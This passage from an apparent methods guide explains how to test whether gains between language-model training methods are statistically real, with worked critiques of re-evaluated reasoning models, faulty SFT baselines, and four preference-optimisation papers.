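A lead of 1.96 standard errors is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The same 3-point gap exceeds this threshold in the first row but not in the second, so a reader who has only the two averages can't tell whether the gap is significant.

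Across many pairs of models, Wang found that the paired standard error on most benchmarks is about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. For a win rate of 30% on AlpacaEval 2, that standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so a 3-point lead is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the threshold even before accounting for training noise. Two models trained from the same starting point on the same data may agree more than a typical pair, which would make the paired standard error smaller.

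Averaging several responses per prompt helps further, because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise once the comparison is paired. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models with accuracies near 50% have to differ by 11 points to reach significance with separate error bars, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero also stops the answers from varying, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. If a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, then at zero temperature it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging more answers per question can no longer reduce the noise. The lower temperature may also change the score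 itself.

### The smallest detectable difference

Before running a comparison, researchers can work out how large a true difference would have to be for them to detect it reliably. They choose a significance level $\alpha$, the chance of a false alarm when the methods are equal, and the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. The smallest detectable difference is then

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\;\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}$$

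With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the two constants are 1.96 and 0.84, so $\delta$ is 2.8 standard errors. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions under plausible assumptions about how much two models agree. That calculation does not include noise from sampled answers or from training.

If training noise gives scores a standard deviation of $\tau$ across seeds and each method has $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between the methods' mean scores is $\tau\sqrt{2/n}$. With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 2 pp, the standard error is 1.3 pp and the smallest detectable difference is 3.5 pp.

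| Seeds per method | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference, one comparison | Same, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 pp | 4.6 pp | 6.0 pp |
| 5 | 1.3 pp | 3.5 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 10 | 0.9 pp | 2.5 pp | 3.3 pp |
| 20 | 0.6 pp | 1.8 pp | 2.3 pp |
| 63 | 0.4 pp | 1.0 pp | 1.3 pp |

*Seed spread 2 pp, power 80%, normal approximation. The last column uses the correction described below.*

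These figures are slightly too low when there are few seeds, because researchers must estimate the spread from the same runs. Correcting for this raises the figure for five seeds and one comparison from 3.5 to about 4 percentage points.

They also leave out data noise, since every run answers the same prompts. If the choice of prompts adds an independent error of 0.8 pp to the difference, the total standard error with five seeds is $\sqrt{1.26^2 + 0.8^2}$, or 1.5 pp, and the smallest detectable difference is 4.2 pp. Running more seeds would not reduce the 0.8 pp error from prompt choice, and adding prompts would hardly reduce the 1.26 pp error from seeds.

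Researchers can detect differences below the limit, but they will often miss them. With five seeds, a true gain of 2 pp reaches significance about 35% of the time and a true gain of 1 pp about 12%. A small study also exaggerates the gains it finds. Significance here requires a measured lead of at least 2.5 pp, so if the true gain is 1 pp, every significant result in favour of the new method overstates it by a factor of 2.5 or more. According to *evalci* (2026), Card and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that many standard language test sets were too small for the effects that papers claimed.

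### Many comparisons and null results

A paper that compares one new method with ten equally good ones, each at the 5% level, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten has to pass at 0.5%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This holds even when the tests are related, as when every comparison uses the same baseline runs, but the correction is then stricter than necessary.

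With five seeds and a spread of 2 pp, correcting for ten tests raises the measured lead needed for significance from 2.5 to 3.6 pp. The number of tests has to include every comparison that could have supported the claim. Comparing one method against three baselines on four benchmarks makes 12 tests, even if only the best result appears in the abstract. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison before they see any results and treating the others as exploratory.

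If a comparison fails such a test, the two methods may still differ. Suppose the measured lead is 1 pp with a standard error of 1.3 pp. The 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +3.5 pp, so the data are compatible with both a small loss and a worthwhile gain. To claim that two methods are practically equal, researchers should fix a margin in advance, say 1 pp either way, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 pp, this requires at least 31 seeds per method, even if the measured difference is exactly zero.

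*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes equivalence tests and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Researchers comparing methods can use the same check. If a team splits ten baseline runs into two groups of five and its procedure often finds a significant difference between them, the procedure underestimates the noise.

### Re-running published reasoning models

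The clearest evidence of how much of this matters in practice comes from mathematical reasoning, where test sets are small and many teams release their models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated dozens of published models with the same software and suitable settings for each. It used six mathematics benchmarks, with ten evaluation seeds on each of the three smallest and three on each of the others.

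Scores on small tests varied widely between evaluation seeds, which change only the sampled answers. For three 1.5-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between runs was 5 to 6 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and about 1 point on MATH-500, which has 500. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, though some of that is probably sampling noise.

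Other teams made four of the models by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B further with reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 in the new evaluation.

| Model | Published score | Re-run | Lead over starting model in re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | +1.0 pp |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% | +7.6 pp |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | +8.3 pp |
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% | +3.3 pp |

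Hochlehnert and colleagues used paired tests to check such leads. They averaged each problem's accuracy over the seeds, subtracted the starting model's average, and marked which differences were significant at the 1% and 0.1% levels. No OpenRS model improved significantly on any of the six benchmarks. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL each improved significantly on three, and a later model, Nemotron-RR, improved significantly on all six. Reinforcement learning from models without such earlier training also gave solid gains on the larger benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models was the most reliable approach, and several models trained this way improved significantly on every benchmark.

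The strict thresholds are sensible because the main results include more than 200 significance tests. Even if no model had improved, about two would pass at the 1% level by chance. But strict thresholds also make a null result on a small benchmark weak evidence that a method doesn't work. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, isn't significant, although the model clearly improved on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

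The conclusions also changed as the study grew. The April 2025 version of *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found robust gains in only one of these reinforcement-learning models, DeepScaleR, and recommended at least ten evaluation seeds on small tests. The October version adds the stronger recent models and recommends 30 seeds.

The researchers evaluated one released copy of each model, so their results don't measure training noise. A significant result shows that the released copy is better than its starting point. Testing whether the method would produce another improved copy from a new seed, or beat a rival method, requires new training runs.

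### Baselines below their known scores

A gain over the starting model can also look large because the researchers evaluated the starting model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Without retraining any models, they compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in the model's official release or in the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the published baseline was well below the known score, and in several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when evaluated properly. Likely causes include an unsuitable prompt format, a poorly chosen temperature, too short a limit on answer length, or a program that failed to recognise correct answers.

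*Spurious Rewards*, the most striking of the seven, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to correctness. Random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Against that higher baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 points for random rewards and about 14 for correct rewards.

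That subtraction uses scores from two different evaluations. A better prompt or answer checker might have raised the trained models' scores as well, in which case the original gains would remain. The official scores also often come from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models weren't given. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a change to the prompt alone. Their comparison is good evidence that the published gains are unreliable, but weaker evidence that the true gains are small.

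If the trained model is available, evaluating it and the baseline in the same way settles whether the gain is real. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The trained models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, which is 12 to 15 points above the properly evaluated baseline.

Training with a random reward provides a further baseline. If a new reward raises this model's score by 25 points and a random one raises it by 21.4, only 3.6 points can be due to what the new reward measures. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many surprising results of this kind, such as learning from a single example or from inaccurate rewards, appear only when the model is already strong on the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning remained effective on harder tasks. *Reasoning or Memorization?*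 reports that such gains seldom carry over to models like Llama, and attributes the unreliable results to problems from the benchmark appearing in the model's training data. A team with a new reward should therefore also test it on a second model family.

### A baseline weakened by software faults

Even a team that evaluates its baseline correctly may have trained it with faulty software. The standard way to train reasoning models is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Several papers had claimed that mixing the two in a single stage works better. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the reported advantage to two faults in the software used for the SFT baselines.

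Both faults concern how the software handles a batch that is too large for memory. It processes the batch in smaller pieces, adds up their gradients, and then updates the model once.

- DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can keep the optimiser in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card. With that setting, it passed on the gradients from the first piece only and dropped the rest.
- OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 response tokens and another 900, each token in the short piece gets five times the weight it should.

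The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each fault present or fixed, using three seeds, and compared the results with those from independent software.

| Supervised fine-tuning run | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original software | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Independent software | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

*Five mathematics benchmarks and one of general knowledge. The ± figures are standard deviations between seeds.*

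Fixing both faults added 5.7 points, about 12 standard errors. Nearly all of that gain came from fixing the optimiser. Fixing the loss as well added 0.6 points, or 2.3 standard errors, which isn't significant with only three seeds per group.

The mixed methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the larger fault lowered only the baseline's score. More seeds wouldn't have revealed it, because the faulty runs had similar scores and an error bar around 48.3 would have looked reassuring.

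Poor tuning weakened another baseline. SRFT, the best of the mixed methods on mathematics, was compared with an SFT baseline whose learning rate was a tenth of that used in the other papers. Limozin and colleagues scored 48.3 when they reproduced this baseline and 53.8 when they used the usual settings, which cuts SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

With reinforcement learning added, the corrected recipe came out ahead of all five mixed methods on mathematics:

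| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed method | 53.2 | 21.5 |

*Average over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.*

The corrected recipe's 3.8-point lead over SRFT on Qwen is less certain than its small variation across seeds suggests, because SRFT's score comes from its own paper. When the researchers re-ran another mixed method, LUFFY, they got 46.3 instead of the published 50.1, so a change of set-up can move a score by as much as the lead. The 22-point lead on Llama is much too large to be explained this way. On benchmarks outside mathematics, SRFT's published average of 62.5 was higher than the corrected recipe's 59.9.

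Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm the baseline software for two of the five methods. They also note that a mixed stage might still help if it started from a correctly trained SFT model, which none of the papers had tried. The faults invalidate the published comparisons but don't show that mixing is useless. They may also have affected work outside mathematics, since the DeepSpeed fault also affected TRL and LLaMA-Factory, two other popular training frameworks.

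### Reproduce the baseline first

Researchers should therefore reproduce the baseline's published score before claiming to beat it. They can do this in two steps, which separate evaluation errors from training errors:

1. Evaluate the baseline's released model with their own prompts, settings and judge. If the score differs from the published one, the evaluation differs.
2. Train the baseline again from the same starting model and data, with the published settings, and evaluate the result in the same way. If only this score is too low, the fault is probably in the training.

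How closely a reproduced baseline should match the published score depends on the noise. Suppose the published score comes from one run, the team averages five runs, and the standard deviation across seeds is 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is $2\sqrt{1 + 1/5}$, or 2.2 points, so even a perfect reproduction may miss the published score by 4.3 points (the 95% limit). This check would usually catch a fault that lowers the score by 8 points but could easily miss one that lowers it by 3.

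A matching score doesn't prove that a baseline is correct either. A team that used the same faulty version of DeepSpeed as the earlier papers could have matched their SFT scores and wrongly concluded that its baseline was correct. Limozin and colleagues recommend checking results across independently written frameworks. A short run in a second framework can be enough to compare the training loss and the size of the gradients, both of which were visibly wrong in the faulty SFT runs.

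If the team's own baseline scores higher than the published one, the new method should beat that higher score. If it scores lower and the team can't find out why, the paper should report both scores. A new method that beats only the lower one hasn't yet been shown to be an improvement. Releasing the trained models and every per-prompt score, as Chandak and colleagues ask, would let readers find such problems and run a paired test, which can't be done with only the two average scores.

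## Checking a published comparison: four worked cases

Most readers can't retrain the models in a paper, but its appendix often contains enough to judge whether checkpoint selection or unequal tuning could explain a reported gain. Six questions cover most of what to look for:

1. Who chose the checkpoint, and on what examples? If they used the reported benchmark, the score contains selection bias.
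2. How many candidates did the researchers choose from for each method? Seeds, settings and abandoned versions count as well as checkpoints.
3. Which values did they try for each method? The learning rate matters here as well as β.
4. Is a chosen value at the edge of the range they searched? If so, a better one may lie outside it.
5. How many seeds did they train with, and how far apart were the results?
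6. Did they measure each policy's KL divergence from the reference model?

The next step is to ask which method each answer favours. If an answer is missing, readers may not be able to tell which method any bias favours, though the omission itself isn't evidence of bias.

The four papers below have different aims. Li compares existing loss functions and proposes no new one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares alignment methods on safety and several other qualities. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training method fixed and varies the judge that supplies the reward. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) proposes a new method and compares it with DPO and SimPO.

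| Paper | Checkpoint | Values tried | Training seeds | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Apparently the last, with two exceptions | One setting per method | Five per DPO variant | Not reported |
| Janiak and colleagues | Not stated | KL penalty for PPO only | No repeats reported | Kept below 6 for PPO |
| Xie and colleagues | Step 800 for every judge | One shared setting | One | Coefficient only |
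| La Cava and Tagarelli | Not stated | Grid search for their method, set values for the baselines | Best seed kept for their method | Not reported |

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, in about 240 runs. The largest experiment compared 20 preference losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs per loss. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, no other loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes accuracy by about 1 percentage point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

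Li writes that each variant used its published default hyperparameters, but the settings table lists SimPO with β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5. As calculated earlier, this gives a target gap, γ/β, of 5 nats per token. La Cava and Tagarelli set β to 2.0 and γ to 1.0, following the recommended ratio of about 0.5, a tenth of Li's. Checkpoint selection isn't a concern here because the only results marked as coming from an earlier checkpoint belong to two reinforcement-learning methods outside this experiment.

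With β this low, pairs that the model already orders correctly get almost as much weight as pairs it orders incorrectly, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart long after the model has learned which is better. In mathematics, a wrong solution may share most of its steps with a right one, so this could also lower the probability of good steps.

A deficit of 11.5 pp is more than eight standard errors, which is too large to be luck, but unsuitable settings could explain it. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues described earlier, lowering the same ratio from 3 to 0.5 raised SimPO's win rate from 3% to almost 50% on one kind of data. The learning rate may also have mattered. Li used 10⁻⁶ for every method, whereas La Cava and Tagarelli gave SimPO a rate two to eleven times higher than DPO's.

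The table of settings covers only four of the 20 variants, so checking the other 16 would require the released configuration files. AlphaPO should be the first to check because, like SimPO, it has no reference model, and it came second to last, 8.1 percentage points behind DPO.

#### SimPO's success at 7 billion parameters

Li's own results provide the best objection to this criticism. With the same listed settings, SimPO scored highest of all methods on the 7-billion-parameter model. If a β of 0.1 were simply wrong for SimPO, it would probably have failed there too.

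This result depends on how the evaluation software reads the answers. Li's main scores use strict matching, which requires the expected answer format. An appendix gives scores with flexible extraction, which accepts other formats.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Strict matching | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
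| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible extraction, SimPO drops from first to fourth. Li takes its higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. But flexible extraction should normally accept a well-formatted answer too, so the software may have extracted the wrong number from some of SimPO's responses, in which case its flexible score of 81.0% is too low. Either way, the scores don't establish that SimPO was the best method at this size. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two ways of scoring differ by less than 1.5 points for every method, so formatting doesn't explain SimPO's deficit there.

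SimPO still gained 10 points over the starting model under strict matching, so its settings were workable at that size. They may suit a large model better than a small one, as Mahadik and colleagues found for some DPO settings. Li attributes the reversed ranking to model size and rules out LoRA because it made little difference at 3 billion parameters. But with only one setting per method, we can't tell whether model size changed which method is better or only how well each method's settings worked.

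The run times also suggest that something besides model size changed. Training took about 12 minutes at 3 billion parameters, with or without LoRA, and about 330 minutes at 7 billion. A model just over twice as large shouldn't take 27 times as long on the same amount of data. The larger runs may have used more data or slower software settings.

#### What five seeds could detect

The finding that no variant beat DPO depends on how large a gain the experiment could have detected. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 pp across seeds. If a variant's scores vary as much, the standard error of the difference is $2.27\sqrt{2/5}$, or 1.44 pp. Dividing the significance level by 19 raises the first constant in the formula for the smallest detectable difference from 1.96 to 3.01, so

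$$\delta = (3.01 + 0.84) \times 1.44 = 5.5\ \text{pp}$$

Allowing for the small number of runs raises the smallest difference detectable with 80% power to nearly 8 percentage points, whereas Li claims 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point. With this much variation, the chance of detecting a 1-point gain after correction is about 1%, and reaching 80% would take around 150 seeds per variant.

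ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, beat DPO by 4.1 pp, with a p-value of 0.013 before correction. Corrected for 19 tests, the interval for its lead runs from about −2 to +10 pp. Li argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion, partly because even the top variant, with a standardised effect above 2, missed significance. But a standardised effect that large is a reason to run more seeds, and it doesn't support the claim that loss functions make a difference of about 1 pp. ORPO's lead may come from its supervised part, since supervised fine-tuning alone scored 54.4% on the same model.

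#### The seed fault

Li also found that the software ignored the seed when it ordered the training data, so runs labelled with different seeds were often the same run repeated. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss, yet the results table gives every variant a non-zero standard deviation, from 0.60 to 5.13 pp. Identical training should give identical scores, because the evaluation always takes the most probable token. The losses and scores may come from different sets of runs, but Li doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the standard deviations and p-values are hard to trust.

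After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. SimPO still trailed DPO, averaging 38.7% against 49.1%. IPO averaged 52.2%, and each of its three runs beat all three DPO runs. Its lead of 3.2 pp is close to the 2.6 pp in the 20-variant table. With so few runs this isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the view that nothing improves on DPO. Li doesn't report corrected three-seed runs for the other 16 variants, or corrected runs at 7 billion parameters, so the standard deviations of 0.0 there don't show that training is stable.

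#### What survives

SimPO with β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5 is clearly worse than DPO in this recipe at 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment also makes it unlikely that any variant, at the settings Li used, beats DPO by much more than 8 percentage points. The results don't establish that SimPO is a worse method than DPO, or that the remaining losses are practically equal. The shared settings probably lowered SimPO's score, though its success on the larger model leaves some doubt.

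One more run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with β at 2.0 and γ at 1.0, would do much to settle the SimPO question. By Li's figures, it would take 14 minutes on one graphics card and cost about 70 cents. Even a single run would be informative, because a score near 50% would be more than five standard deviations above SimPO's current average.

Two of Li's other comparisons need similar care. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 pp, which Li attributes to online training. But the GRPO runs had no KL penalty, while DPO had a β of 0.1, so some of the lead could come from GRPO's weaker constraint. Li also reports that the ranking changes on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems, with SimPO rising from last to second. The five methods' scores on MATH span only 0.54 pp, less than the standard error of a single score (about 0.6 pp), so the new order may be due to chance.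 The small spread supports Li's claim that large differences on GSM8K don't necessarily carry over to other tests.

### A KL penalty tuned for one method

Janiak and colleagues aligned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, using a mix of general instructions and safety data. They used a larger language model to judge the answers. They conclude that DPO and PPO are the safest methods and that PPO best balances concise answers with proactive ones, which refuse a harmful request but offer a safe alternative.

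Their appendix shows that they didn't treat the methods equally. For PPO, they took most settings from earlier work and tuned the KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals (refusals to answer harmless questions) rose steeply beyond that "on the evaluation set". For the other methods, they list one value each (β at 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO and ORPO) and report no search.

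If the evaluation set was also the reporting set, PPO's false-refusal rate contains selection bias, but not much. At a rate of 1% on the 1,033 test prompts that resemble the training data, the standard error is 0.3 pp. Choosing the best of three equally good penalties would lower the reported rate by less than 0.3 pp on average. PPO's results on other prompts don't suggest an unfair advantage either:

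| | False refusals | Harmful requests answered | Concise answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.4% | 58.1% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 56.1% |
| DPO | 2.2% | 11.0% | 25.6% |
| KTO | 0.9% | 28.6% | 31.9% |
| ORPO | 1.7% | 41.6% | 44.1% |

*Prompts from outside the training distribution, sampling temperature 1.0. An answer counts as concise if the judge finds it at least as concise as a reference answer.*

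PPO has the highest false-refusal rate in this table, although it is the only method tuned to avoid false refusals. At a temperature of 0.1, its rate is 0.9%, similar to the other methods' rates.

The limit on divergence could matter more than the selection bias. Janiak and colleagues kept PPO fairly close to the supervised model, which already gave fairly concise answers. They don't report how far DPO moved. If it moved much further, its long answers may result from that distance, and DPO with a higher β might be as concise as PPO. The limit therefore probably increased PPO's lead in conciseness. It may also have made PPO look less safe by keeping it from learning to refuse more often. DPO's 7-point lead on harmful requests might shrink or disappear if PPO could move further.

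Neither effect is certain without the missing KL values, which Janiak and colleagues could measure on the models they already have. If DPO's divergence is well above 6, they could run DPO once more, with β raised so that its divergence matches PPO's, and see whether the difference in conciseness remains.

Comparing the paper's tables also reveals a discrepancy at a temperature of 0.1. One table puts PPO's conciseness on prompts that resemble the training data at 64%, while another implies 31%. The tables agree at a temperature of 1.0, so the conclusion about conciseness is safer there. ORPO trails DPO by 31 points on safety, which is much too large a gap to come from how the researchers tuned PPO, but they don't report whether other settings would have helped ORPO.

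### One recipe for several reward judges

Xie and colleagues ask whether a small model can replace a larger one as the judge in reinforcement learning. The judge receives a science question, an answer and a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. They compare a generative judge, which writes "yes" or "no" for each criterion, with a probe, which is a small classifier that makes the same decision from a language model's internal activations.

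They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO five times, each time with a different judge. GPT-4o then scored the results on 100 reserved questions.

| Reward judge | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
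| 8B generative judge | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every run used the same data, a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. This is a sound design for testing the effect of swapping the judge in an existing recipe. The loss is the same in every run, and all the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The judges' rewards are still distributed differently within that range. In eight sampled groups of four answers, the 8B probe gave almost the same high reward to every answer within a group. GRPO normally divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, so a KL coefficient of 0.02 is equivalent to 0.0002 on the raw reward when that standard deviation is 0.01 and to 0.004 when it is 0.2. The shared coefficient may therefore have constrained the policy trained with the 8B probe much less than the others, while the division magnified tiny differences between the probe's rewards.

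A fixed checkpoint is also a reasonable choice for this question, but step 800 wasn't the end of the planned schedule. With 1,600 prompts, eight per step and five epochs, the full schedule has 1,000 steps. The software saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, so step 800 was the fourth of five possible checkpoints. Xie and colleagues also ran development checks. If they chose step 800 or the KL coefficient using trial runs with the 1.7B probe, those choices may suit that probe better than the other judges. A judge whose policy over-optimises sooner, perhaps the 8B probe, could have done better at step 400. Scores at one step can't show whether these choices widened or narrowed the 1.7B probe's lead over the generative judge, if they affected it at all.

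Other features of the comparison favour the 1.7B probe more clearly. Xie and colleagues trained the probes on labels from GPT-4o, which also gave the final scores, but didn't train the generative judge this way. A policy trained with a probe therefore learns to score well on an approximation of GPT-4o's grading. In a blind audit, human raters preferred the 1.7B probe's policy to the starting model on 72 of 100 questions, so training did improve the policy, but the audit didn't include the generative judge's policy.

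There were also four probes and only one generative judge. Xie and colleagues first call the 1.7B probe the natural candidate because it is small and accurate on fixed answers, but later say they selected the judge by the quality of the resulting policy. If they chose it by the scores in the table and the four probes were equally good, picking the best would add about 0.02 on average to its measured lead over the generative judge, assuming the errors correlate at 0.7. That lead is only 0.049, with a standard error of about 0.03 under the same assumption. With one seed per judge, a lead this small isn't enough to conclude that the small probe trains a better policy.

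The paper's practical claim is better supported. The probe took 2.3 hours of judging time and the generative judge took 25, so a user who wants a fast judge needs to know only that the probe isn't much worse. Under the same assumption about correlation, the interval for the difference in score runs from roughly 0 to 0.10, before allowing for variation between training runs.

Xie and colleagues could check the choice of training step by scoring both runs' earlier saved checkpoints on separate questions, which needs no new training. They could also have a judge other than GPT-4o score the same answers, to test how much the probe gains from imitating GPT-4o. If the probe's lead remained after both checks, the next check would be to repeat both runs with a second seed.

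### A tuned method against fixed baselines

La Cava and Tagarelli steer a model without training it. They record its internal activity on 100 preferred and 100 rejected answers, subtract one average from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the model writes. Across five models, this raised scores by a relative average of 14% on GSM8K and 22% on the programming test HumanEval, or about 7 percentage points on each.

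The baselines were DPO and SimPO with fixed hyperparameters. An earlier version of the paper trained only DPO, on the same 100 preference pairs. The current version adds SimPO, trains both methods on 1,000 and 10,000 pairs as well, and reports the best benchmark score across the three dataset sizes. This comparison is fairer, and SimPO's β and γ have the recommended ratio, but the paper's method and the baselines still had very different amounts of search.

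La Cava and Tagarelli ran a grid search for their own method and report the best seed, token position, layer and steering strength separately for each model and task. The seed determines which 100 pairs they use, so they treated it as another setting to optimise. They recommend tuning the strength on held-out preference data, but don't name a separate selection set for the results they report.

The tests are small enough for this to matter. They used reduced versions of the benchmarks, and the HumanEval scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 problems. With 100 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 pp. If they tried ten seeds at each of five strengths, they had 50 candidates to choose from. With equally good candidates and errors that correlate at 0.7, the best would score about 6 pp too high on average, and the best of three baseline runs about 2 pp too high. This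 4 pp difference is about as large as the new method's average lead over SimPO on HumanEval. They don't state how many seeds they tried, so the real bias could be smaller or larger.

La Cava and Tagarelli treat gains above 2% as significant because the reduced benchmarks estimate full scores with an average error of up to 2%. This threshold does not account for choosing the best of many configurations.

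The DPO runs were also very short:

| Preference pairs | Updates | Warm-up steps | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 9 | 5 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | about 16 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | about 39 | 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

*Updates calculated from the number of pairs, epochs and batch size.*

The learning rate rises to its peak during warm-up, so at least half of each DPO run took place below the intended rate. The shorter runs by Mahadik and colleagues had about 469 updates, with peak rates mostly above 10⁻⁶. SimPO had higher rates and almost no warm-up, but just as few updates.

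The results are consistent with weak baselines. On GSM8K, the steered Mistral model scored 53%, which La Cava and Tagarelli report as 29% better than preference training. This implies that the preference-trained model scored about 41%, below the original model's 45%. Preference training can fail for other reasons, such as unsuitable data, but when a baseline makes the model worse, researchers need to search over learning rates and run lengths before concluding that the method is inferior.

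The grid search and the short baseline runs probably raised the reported gain, but the range of steering strengths searched may have lowered it. The best strength was 0.2 for four of the ten combinations of model and task, and no lower value appears among the chosen settings. If 0.2 was the bottom of the search range, a lower strength might have worked even better.

The speed advantage is also smaller than it looks. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, finding the steering direction took about 25 seconds and DPO took 2,444, about 98 times as long. The 25 seconds appear to cover only one direction, so ten seeds would take about 250 seconds, plus the time to evaluate every candidate. Steering would probably still be faster, especially for someone who needs many versions of one model.

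A longer DPO run would test the baseline: with the same 10,000 pairs, reducing the batch size to 32 would raise the number of updates per epoch from 39 to about 312. La Cava and Tagarelli could check the selection bias without any training by running the configurations they chose for mathematics on those of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that are outside the reduced version. The standard error of a score on those problems is about 1.4 percentage points. If the gain there is still close to 7 points, the grid search did little to inflate it.
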